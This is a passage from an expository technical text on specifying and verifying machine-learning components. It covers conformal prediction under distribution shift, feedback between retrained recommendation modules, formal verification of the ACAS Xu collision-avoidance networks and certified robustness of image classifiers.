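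If the developers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each calibration example by its kind's new share divided by its old share. When night images go from 2 to 40 per cent, each night image counts 20 times and each day image about 0.6 times. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that the relation between input and answer must stay the same and that the developers must know or estimate the weights. The correction also needs enough examples of the kind that has become common. With two night images among the 99, a new night image would get an unlimited interval, because the method also weights the new image, and this weight alone is more than a tenth of the total.

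Often nobody knows the new mix. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, trained a second model to estimate which group an image belongs to and used its estimates as weights. They divided images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 26 groups and simulated 100 different mixes, aiming for 95 per cent coverage. Standard conformal prediction fell short on some mixes, while the weighted methods held about 95 per cent on all of them. Calibrating for the hardest group also kept the guarantee, but it produced needlessly large prediction sets, with coverage far above the target. The proof requires the second model's estimates to be right on average for every mix that might occur. Every test mix consisted of the same 26 groups, so the result does not extend to kinds of image missing from the calibration set.

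The method in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) needs no list of groups. The user limits the shift by assuming that scores move by at most ε, except in a fraction ρ of cases, which may change arbitrarily. For 90 per cent coverage with ρ = 0.05, the method takes roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th and adds ε. The guarantee then holds for every shift within the limit. If ρ reaches 0.1, the whole permitted error rate, the sets become uninformative. The customer with 40 per cent night images has replaced 38 per cent of the original mix, so a limit stated in terms of images would be useless to her. The scores may have shifted less than the images, but she would need labelled night images or a further assumption to establish that.

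With a small labelled sample from the new population, she could recalibrate, which alone restores the average guarantee. Zhou and his co-authors assume such a sample and spread the coverage more evenly by training an "audit" model to predict where the old model will be wrong and enlarging the answer sets there. They tested this on tumour detection in tissue images, 90 per cent from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10 per cent from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled images, every method they compared reached 90 per cent coverage overall. Standard conformal prediction fell well short on the images where the old model was unreliable, and the audited versions did better there with sets of similar average size. One version also guarantees coverage for groups that the audit model defines, but these groups match the unreliable images only as far as the audit model is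 accurate.

Methods that work from unlabelled images have to assume a limit on the shift or accept some loss of coverage. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) let the model label the new images itself and derive a lower bound on coverage that holds if the shift is bounded. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2 per cent on six data sets, with sets 37 per cent smaller than a worst-case method's. This is useful, but the gap was measured in experiments and is not guaranteed to stay that small.

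Each of these methods needs a list of groups, a limit on the shift or a labelled sample in place of exchangeability. Bottou's clever programmer has a use in mind that the supplier has never heard of, and has given the supplier none of these.

### Modules that learn from each other's output

So far the model has stayed fixed after training. Many websites instead retrain their models continually on what visitors click. Bottou argued that this causes a separate problem by making each module's training data depend on what all the other modules do.

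Even a single module can bias its own estimates this way. Bottou described a common model that computes the probability of a click as the product of a position effect and an item effect, which he called clickability. After each retraining, the site puts the item with the highest estimated clickability at the top. The model is slightly wrong because the position effect also depends on the context, such as the kind of visitor. In his example, the true effects of the top and second positions are 0.8 and 0.2 in one context, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The model uses a single pair of values for both contexts, say 0.7 and 0.3.

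In the first context, suppose an item with a true clickability of 0.10 is ranked above one with 0.12. Visitors click on the top item with probability 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the model estimates its clickability as 0.08 / 0.7 ≈ 0.114. For the better item, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.08. The worse item stays on top, and each retraining confirms the mistake. In the other context, the error is reversed. Whichever item is on top gets the lower estimate, so the two can swap places every time the model retrains.

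In Bottou's other example, a red team's code chooses which recommendations to show. It can estimate click rates only for items that visitors have seen often enough, so it shows a small share of random recommendations to discover good ones. A blue team's code chooses fonts and colours for the whole page to emphasise what visitors will like. Its model soon learns that some of the red team's recommendations are not very good and prints them in a smaller font.

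Visitors then click on the random recommendations even less. The red team concludes from the data that there is little left to discover and reduces the exploration. When it tries new features in its click model, randomised tests show a drop in performance, so it concludes that it got the model right the first time. Both teams followed good practice, and the red team even ran controlled experiments, but these measured its own recommendations together with the blue team's fonts. Bottou argued that relying on a manager to notice such problems does not scale beyond a few teams.

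Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google reported similar trouble the same year in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They found strict boundaries between modules hard to enforce when nobody can write down what a learned module should do. They summed up the effect as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model change, retraining can alter the weight the model gives to all the others.

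Improving one model can make another worse. Suppose one model produces a signal that is consistently too high, and a second model has learned to allow for this. If the first team corrects the signal, the second model will overcorrect. Meyer's rule for subcontractors doesn't prevent this, because it protects callers who rely only on the contract, and the second model was fitted to the signal's actual behaviour, including its faults. The first team may not know that the second model exists if that model reads the signal from a log file. Sculley and colleagues recommended access restrictions to prevent such undeclared use, and frozen versions of signals that change only after testing, though a frozen version can go out of date.

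### Ordinary software leaks too

Modules written as rules also affect each other in ways their specifications leave out. Programmers call this a leaking abstraction, and Bottou conceded that it happens in ordinary software, "but less". The Google engineers noted that classical software engineering already had names for undeclared users and unnecessary dependencies. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

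Even the sorting routine is less dependable than Bottou claimed in his comparison, where he said that it sorts the data "however strange". The standard format for floating-point numbers includes a special value, "not a number", which is neither smaller than, larger than nor equal to any other value. A typical sorting routine can leave a list that contains this value in the wrong order.

This objection shows that contracts don't completely isolate ordinary modules. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between strong and weak contracts, because a programmer can repair the sorting contract by adding one sentence that requires the comparison to put any two values in a consistent order. One sentence about the horizontal bias could likewise have repaired the contract on Ariane 5. Someone who learns that a recogniser fails at night can also add "daytime images only", but this rules out one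 known failure and leaves the rest of the precondition as vague as before.

The difference in how modules interfere with each other is more one of degree. Two ordinary programs can also affect each other through the outside world, as trading programs do through prices. Compilers and linkers can trace dependencies in code, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were much less common. Better tools could narrow that gap, though they would still not provide a definition of a mouse.

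### Is recognising a concept a stronger contract?

Bottou wanted artificial intelligence to produce a classifier that recognises a concept, which he argued would be a stronger contract than working well under a certain distribution. He said that concepts exist independently of how often each pattern appears. For example, a car photographed in an unusual place is still a car, even if such photographs are rare in the training data.

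He is right in the sense of contract theory. A program that identified cars correctly in every image would have a low error rate under every distribution, including the customer's, in which 40 per cent of the images are taken at night. The reverse does not hold, because a program with a low error rate on one mix of images may fail on another. The concept contract therefore implies the statistical one and requires less of the caller.

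The object recogniser's postcondition, "returns 'car' exactly when the image shows a car", relies on a word that nobody can define. People can still judge individual images and so recognise violations, although they may disagree about a toy car or a wreck. They cannot prove that no violations remain, and any images they use for testing come from some distribution. This contract is still a meaningful goal. Local robustness is a weaker contract that requires only that the answer stay the same for images close to a given one. It avoids the undefined word but covers much less.

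Bottou proposed changing what developers measure. The approaches he listed included conformal prediction and selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. He also suggested counting the different inputs that a system handles correctly instead of measuring its average accuracy. In web search, a few queries are extremely common and many are rare. Doubling the training data hardly improves average accuracy, because the common queries already had enough examples, but it still increases the number of rare queries that the system gets right. A system that improves on this measure depends less on how often each query occurs, which is a step towards the concept contract. However, the count includes only queries for which somebody knows the right answer.

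## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with a written specification

A learned component can have an ordinary contract if people can describe its inputs and outputs in numbers. The standard example is an experimental neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in distances, angles and speeds instead of pictures. Engineers have written preconditions and postconditions for these networks, and programs called verifiers have proved that the networks satisfy most of the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold.

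### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to an aircraft, the ownship, to keep it away from another, the intruder. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The designers scored each advisory in advance for many situations and stored the scores in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older on-board electronics.

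*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how engineers trained networks to approximate the table. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and performed as well as the table in simulations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to shrink the table, which is to store it as a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

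The system has seven inputs: the distance ρ between the aircraft, the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each combination of these values with the five possible previous advisories, 45 networks in total. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

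Each network contains 300 units in six layers. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

The table supplied the right scores for training, so nobody had to label examples by hand. But the network also produces an answer for every point between the table's entries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) noted that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no such test can rule out a wrong answer between the simulated cases.

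### One property as a contract

Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford University, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The first, φ₁, concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. As a Hoare triple, with N for the network and s for its five scores, it reads

{ρ ≥ 55,947.691 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60}
s := N(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int)
{s_COC ≤ 1,500},

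where s_COC is the score for clear of conflict. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second. The intruder is thus at least 17 km away and flying at no more than 66 km/h, while the ownship is flying at 1,256 km/h or more. The precondition leaves the two angles free, so the intruder may be in any direction and heading anywhere.

A program could check this precondition with three comparisons and the postcondition with one. A caller of the object recogniser could check neither.

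### How a verifier proves it

Testing cannot cover infinitely many inputs, so a verifier searches for a counterexample. It keeps the precondition, replaces the postcondition with its negation, s_COC > 1,500, and looks for an input that satisfies both. Any such input violates the property. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for every input the precondition permits.

The ReLU function makes verification hard. Without it, all the conditions would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities, would settle the question. ReLU consists of two linear pieces. If z ≥ 0, the unit is active and outputs z; if z ≤ 0, it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes one of these cases for every unit, the whole network is linear.

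Katz and colleagues used a network with two ReLU units as an example. Its input is a single number x, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

They described the output as identical to the input, but their equations give this result only for x ≥ 0. For negative x the output is −x. Suppose the precondition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the postcondition is y ≤ 2. The verifier looks for an x with y > 2 and splits the search into four cases:

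| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output | Can y exceed 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 2 | y = x | No, at most 2 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | y = −x | No, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 | y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | y = 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the contract holds for every real number from −1 to 2. With the stricter postcondition y ≤ 1.5, the first case would contain a counterexample such as x = 1.8.

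For 300 units, the same method could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating bounds. If the precondition were 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 2, the first unit would always be active and the second always inactive, so there would be no cases to split. With the original precondition, the first unit's output is at most 2 and the second's is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is too weak to prove y ≤ 2 because the calculation treats the two outputs as independent, although they cannot both be large for the same x. The verifier therefore has to split on at least one unit.

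Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, also delays splitting. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent at first and repairs them one unit at a time. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, it raises y to 0.5. The first unit's output must then be 0.5, so its input and x must also be 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output correctly stays at 0. Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without splitting. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

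Some questions will still take very long to answer. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is always fast.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check 171 pairs of a network and a property. It proved that the property held for 130 pairs, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five.

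| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| φ₂ | Same as φ₁ | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| φ₃ | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 hold | 8 hours |
| φ₄ | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 hold | 3 hours |
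| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 holds | 5 hours |
| φ₆ | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 holds | 50 hours |
| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, previously weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| φ₉ | Intruder near, previously weak right | Strong left | 1 holds | 28 hours |
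| φ₁₀ | Distant intruder | Clear of conflict | 1 holds | 6 hours |

The 41 proofs for φ₁ took 2.7 hours each on average and about 1.5 million splits in total. On eight much simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

The violation of φ₈ was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

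The 35 violations of φ₂ turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. In Meyer's terms, the bug was in the contract, which did not allow for this bias.

Property φ₁ limits the score for clear of conflict but does not determine which advisory the network selects. Even if all four networks that timed out on φ₁ were among the 35 that violated φ₂, at least 31 networks satisfy φ₁ and still rank clear of conflict last for some distant, slow intruder.

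### Verifiers in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 tools, compared with the seven listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

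ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu cases, testing φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools solved every case, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47, at least 35 of which involve φ₂. The property holds in all of the first 45 cases in the results, which, judging by their order, test φ₁. PyRAT, a French tool, solved each of these in under three seconds. Part of this speed comes from newer hardware, since most of the tools run on graphics processors.

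The leading tools calculate bounds for whole layers at once and split only where the bounds are too loose. Splitting is still essential. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, answered only 92 of the 186 questions.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about that classifier, but only 38 of 60 in a set of image questions, many of them chosen for their difficulty.

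These answers are only as reliable as the tools. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the given input, but a claim that a property holds has no such simple check. VNN-COMP accepts such a claim unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. In one set of 200 questions about image networks, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, although it had given ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

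Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, even though its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs with their answers, which would help with this problem if a separate program could check the proofs.

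### Properties that cover little of the behaviour

The ten properties are far from a complete specification. φ₁ applies to about one part in 5,000 of the input space by volume, measured over the full range of distances and speeds for which the developers trained the networks. φ₃ applies to about one part in 40 million, because it restricts all five inputs. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a head-on encounter matters more than most others. But φ₃ covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so its proof does not show what the networks do when the same intruder is 1,900 feet away.

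Engineers can add properties, but like the developers of Ariane 5's software, they have to think of the right ones. Some of this work can be automated. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a method that identifies regions of the input space and uses Reluplex to check whether the network is safe throughout each one. Proofs about the whole aircraft can then use the results as contracts. The method finds regions that nobody had thought to specify, but it leaves gaps between them.

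Another option is to round the inputs to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, and if that number is small enough, a program can run the network on all of them. The method works for a network of any size or type, but it effectively turns the network back into a table. It also needs a rule for judging each answer, which the original table could provide for the inputs it lists.

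### Proofs about real numbers

Even with a correct compiler and correct hardware, which Hoare's proofs assumed, a proof about a neural network may not apply to the running program. Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer rounds after every step. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1.

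Verifiers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and recalculated their equations whenever it exceeded 0.000001, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that the gap matters in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a verifier's proof about a network someone else had trained. They also constructed networks that make another verifier give wrong answers. They concluded that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or allow for the worst case.

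A proof can, in principle, allow for the worst-case rounding error. If rounding can change the clear-of-conflict score by at most 0.1, a proof that the exact score is at most 1,499.9 also establishes φ₁ for the computed score. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For most other tools, a proof that holds by a tiny margin deserves less trust than one that holds by a larger margin.

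In 2026, VNN-COMP began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly, with the organisers calculating the output using one fixed version of the software. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the precondition by a small tolerance, so two tools could both receive credit for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the limit may still be valid on one implementation and invalid on another.

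### From one advisory to a whole flight

All ten properties concern a single run of a network. In flight, the network operates in a closed loop, because each turn the aircraft makes changes the distance and angles that form the next input. An advisory that is reasonable at one moment can still be part of a sequence that ends in a collision, for instance if left and right turns alternate and cancel each other out.

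Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such sequences by working backwards from collisions. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided these states into small cells and calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier. They ran the networks, with rounded inputs, to find the earlier positions from which the advisory would lead into the cell. They repeated this until there were no earlier positions left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

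If no path leads back that far, the rounded system is safe for the same reason that a loop invariant holds. The flight starts outside the set of states that lead to a collision, and no step can enter that set. If a path leads back that far, rounding may be the cause, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with finer grids until they found collisions in the original system too.

They found such collisions even under assumptions that all favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight ahead at constant speed. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the ownship's speed. In contract terms, they strengthened the precondition, and the aircraft's operator would have to keep to the new limits.

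Closed-loop proofs have also succeeded for other networks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. They were made public because parts of the real family were still under development and unavailable. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, now has a category for closed-loop systems with neural networks, which Sasaki (2026) describes as complementary to VNN-COMP.

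The ACAS Xu contracts also depend on accurate sensors, because they apply to the numbers that reach the network. If an intruder is 10 km away and a faulty sensor reports 17.5 km, φ₁ may hold for the reported distance without guaranteeing anything about the actual encounter. When a camera and another learned component supply the numbers, a closed-loop proof also needs a bound on the error in their estimates.

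## Image classifiers and robustness as a substitute specification

The ACAS Xu properties begin with comparisons between physical quantities such as distances and speeds. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, receives only pixel values. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Nobody knows how to write the precondition "the image shows a cat" as a condition on those numbers. Moving the cat one pixel to the left may change most of them even though the picture still shows a cat, while replacing a small cat in the background with a small dog changes only a few.

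Researchers therefore prove a property that does not mention cats. Local robustness requires a classifier f to give the same answer for every image x′ that is close to a chosen image x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, and ε is the largest distance allowed. As a Hoare triple, with the answer stored in c, the property reads

{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} c := f(x′) {c = f(x)}.

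The precondition limits the distance and the postcondition fixes the answer. A program that has both images can check both conditions.

The information that x shows a cat comes from a person who looked at the image and labelled it. Suppose the label is right, the network gives the same label, and every image within distance ε of x also shows a cat. A proof of local robustness then guarantees that the network gives the right answer for every image in this set, called a ball, including images nobody has ever seen. But the formula itself doesn't guarantee that the answer for x is right or that the ball contains only cats.

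### What counts as close

Researchers mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. The ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ₂ limit of 36/255 lets one value move by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

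Researchers study such small changes because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to change the network's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these alterations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. They also describe how researchers repeatedly show that a defence works against known attacks, only for a better attack to weaken it later. A proof, by contrast, covers every attack that stays within the ball.

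### How a classifier can supply its own proof

A verifier of the kind used on ACAS Xu can search the ball for a counterexample, but this takes too long for many large networks. Some classifiers are built to return every answer with a certificate, a radius within which the answer provably stays the same.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves its list of scores by more than that distance. The top score's lead over the next can then shrink by at most √2 times the distance, which happens when one score falls as the other rises. If "cat" scores 3.1 and "dog" 2.6, the answer remains "cat" for every change with an ℓ₂ length below 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35, or about 90/255. Computing this bound takes a single run of the network. However, every layer must meet the limit, and the attention layers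 in transformers, the design behind most language models, do not. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of older designs.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the radius as

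(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the radius is about 0.64. The program can only estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

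### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest figures for 1-Lipschitz networks. The table gives the paper's best result at the smallest radius for each image set, plus results at larger radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

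| Image set | ε (ℓ₂) | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR networks were trained with extra images from an image generator. Without these images, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 was 73.2 per cent. The two ImageNet rows describe different networks, because the team trained one for each radius. The network trained for the larger radius misclassifies 59 per cent of unaltered images.

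Smoothing does better on ImageNet if a small chance of error is acceptable. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45.0 per cent at ε = 1 and 28.0 per cent at ε = 2 for a method that combines smoothing with training on adversarial examples. Methods that first remove the noise with an image generator score higher but take more computing time.

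For the ℓ∞ distance, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 of up to 62.7 per cent at 2/255 and 35.3 per cent at 8/255. The second figure was not the record, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the state of the art at that radius. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma confirm that training for certificates often lowers ordinary accuracy. Their method tries to reduce this drop by having the network imitate another that was trained on adversarial examples.

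A certificate for one distance measure may be of little use for another. The 2025 study's own network had a certified accuracy of 42.5 per cent at an ℓ₂ radius of 108/255. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to eight steps, the network classified only 21.0 per cent of images correctly.

Certified accuracy combines two kinds of guarantee. Each certified test image has a proof that covers the whole ball around it. The percentage is only a weak contract, because it is a count over a test set.

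### Stable and wrong

A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is robust at every radius ε. On CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten shows a cat, its certified accuracy is 10 per cent at every ε. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers for this reason, but a deployed classifier has no label to check its answer against. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong for nearby inputs. Certifying correctness would require the ground truth at the moment of use, and they know of no method that comes close to providing such a guarantee.

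Local robustness also cannot hold for every image, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. Changing one colour value by one step at a time can turn any picture of a cat into any picture of a dog. The classifier's answer has to change somewhere along the way, and at that point two almost identical pictures get different answers. Developers can therefore demand robustness only around chosen images, and the guarantee does not cover a picture that is far from all of them.

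### When the ball contains another class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite of the usual adversarial example. They altered images within the ball so that people would see a different class but the network's answer would stay the same. They used MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to fairly large changes.

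Their program took a digit, searched for the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used that image to make an altered version of the original within the limit. It made 100 altered images for each distance and limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. People classified unaltered digits reliably. All of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 such images, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

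| Limit (ℓ∞) | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% successful | 26% successful |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% successful | 88% successful |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified at 87 per cent for ε = 0.4. On the 100 images the program made with that limit, the network returned the original label 96 per cent of the time, consistent with its certificate. But its answers matched the people's labels on only 63 per cent of these images and on 12 per cent of those made by hand, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits.

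The proof was correct, but the contract was at fault because it required the network to ignore changes that people do not ignore. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel can become as light as 0.4 and a white one as dark as 0.6. A person may see a new digit in the grey areas, but a program that checks whether each pixel is lighter than 0.5 will always recover the original, so it would be provably robust and still disagree with people.

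One could answer that the limit was too generous. At ε = 0.5, every digit could become the same uniform grey rectangle, so 0.4 is close to the point where the requirement stops making sense. The limits for photographs are far smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, whereas certification commonly uses 8/255. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ₂ change of 19. A radius of 1 is almost certainly too small to allow such a replacement.

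This defence of the current certificates relies on conceding how little they cover. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 steps out of 255 leaves the object recognisable, but the ℓ₂ change is about 30 times as large as the radius of 36/255. A ball large enough to include the brightened photograph would also include many images of other things. Random noise with the same ℓ₂ length as the pineapple is invisible, so no single limit on ℓ₂ distance can require a classifier to ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple.

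Tramèr and colleagues also found signs of harm at smaller limits. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than a network without such training. With ε = 0.3, the ordinary network matched people's new labels on a third of the successful images, while a network trained for that limit matched them on none. There were only 21 successful images, so the exact shares mean little, but the networks trained for larger limits consistently did worse. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

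Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance that would solve the problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The distance would have to place every picture of a cat closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any image perfectly by choosing the nearest example. Defining the distance therefore requires the same definition of a cat that was missing from the precondition.

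### People as the reference

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed basing the acceptable change on human performance instead of choosing it. They measure how much an image can change before people start to make mistakes, then require the model to tolerate the same amount.

They replaced the distance between pixel values with a measure of visual change, Δ, based on existing formulas that predict how people judge image quality. Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture loses its information. To choose image transformations, they compared 50 from two software libraries with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Forty-five could cause a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept one per checklist entry, which left eight.

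About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further processing in the brain, and then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per photograph, 80,000 in all. They used a statistical test to find the value of Δ at which people's accuracy fell below its level on the originals, and did the same for consistency, which is how often people's answers for the changed photograph and the original agreed.

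| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
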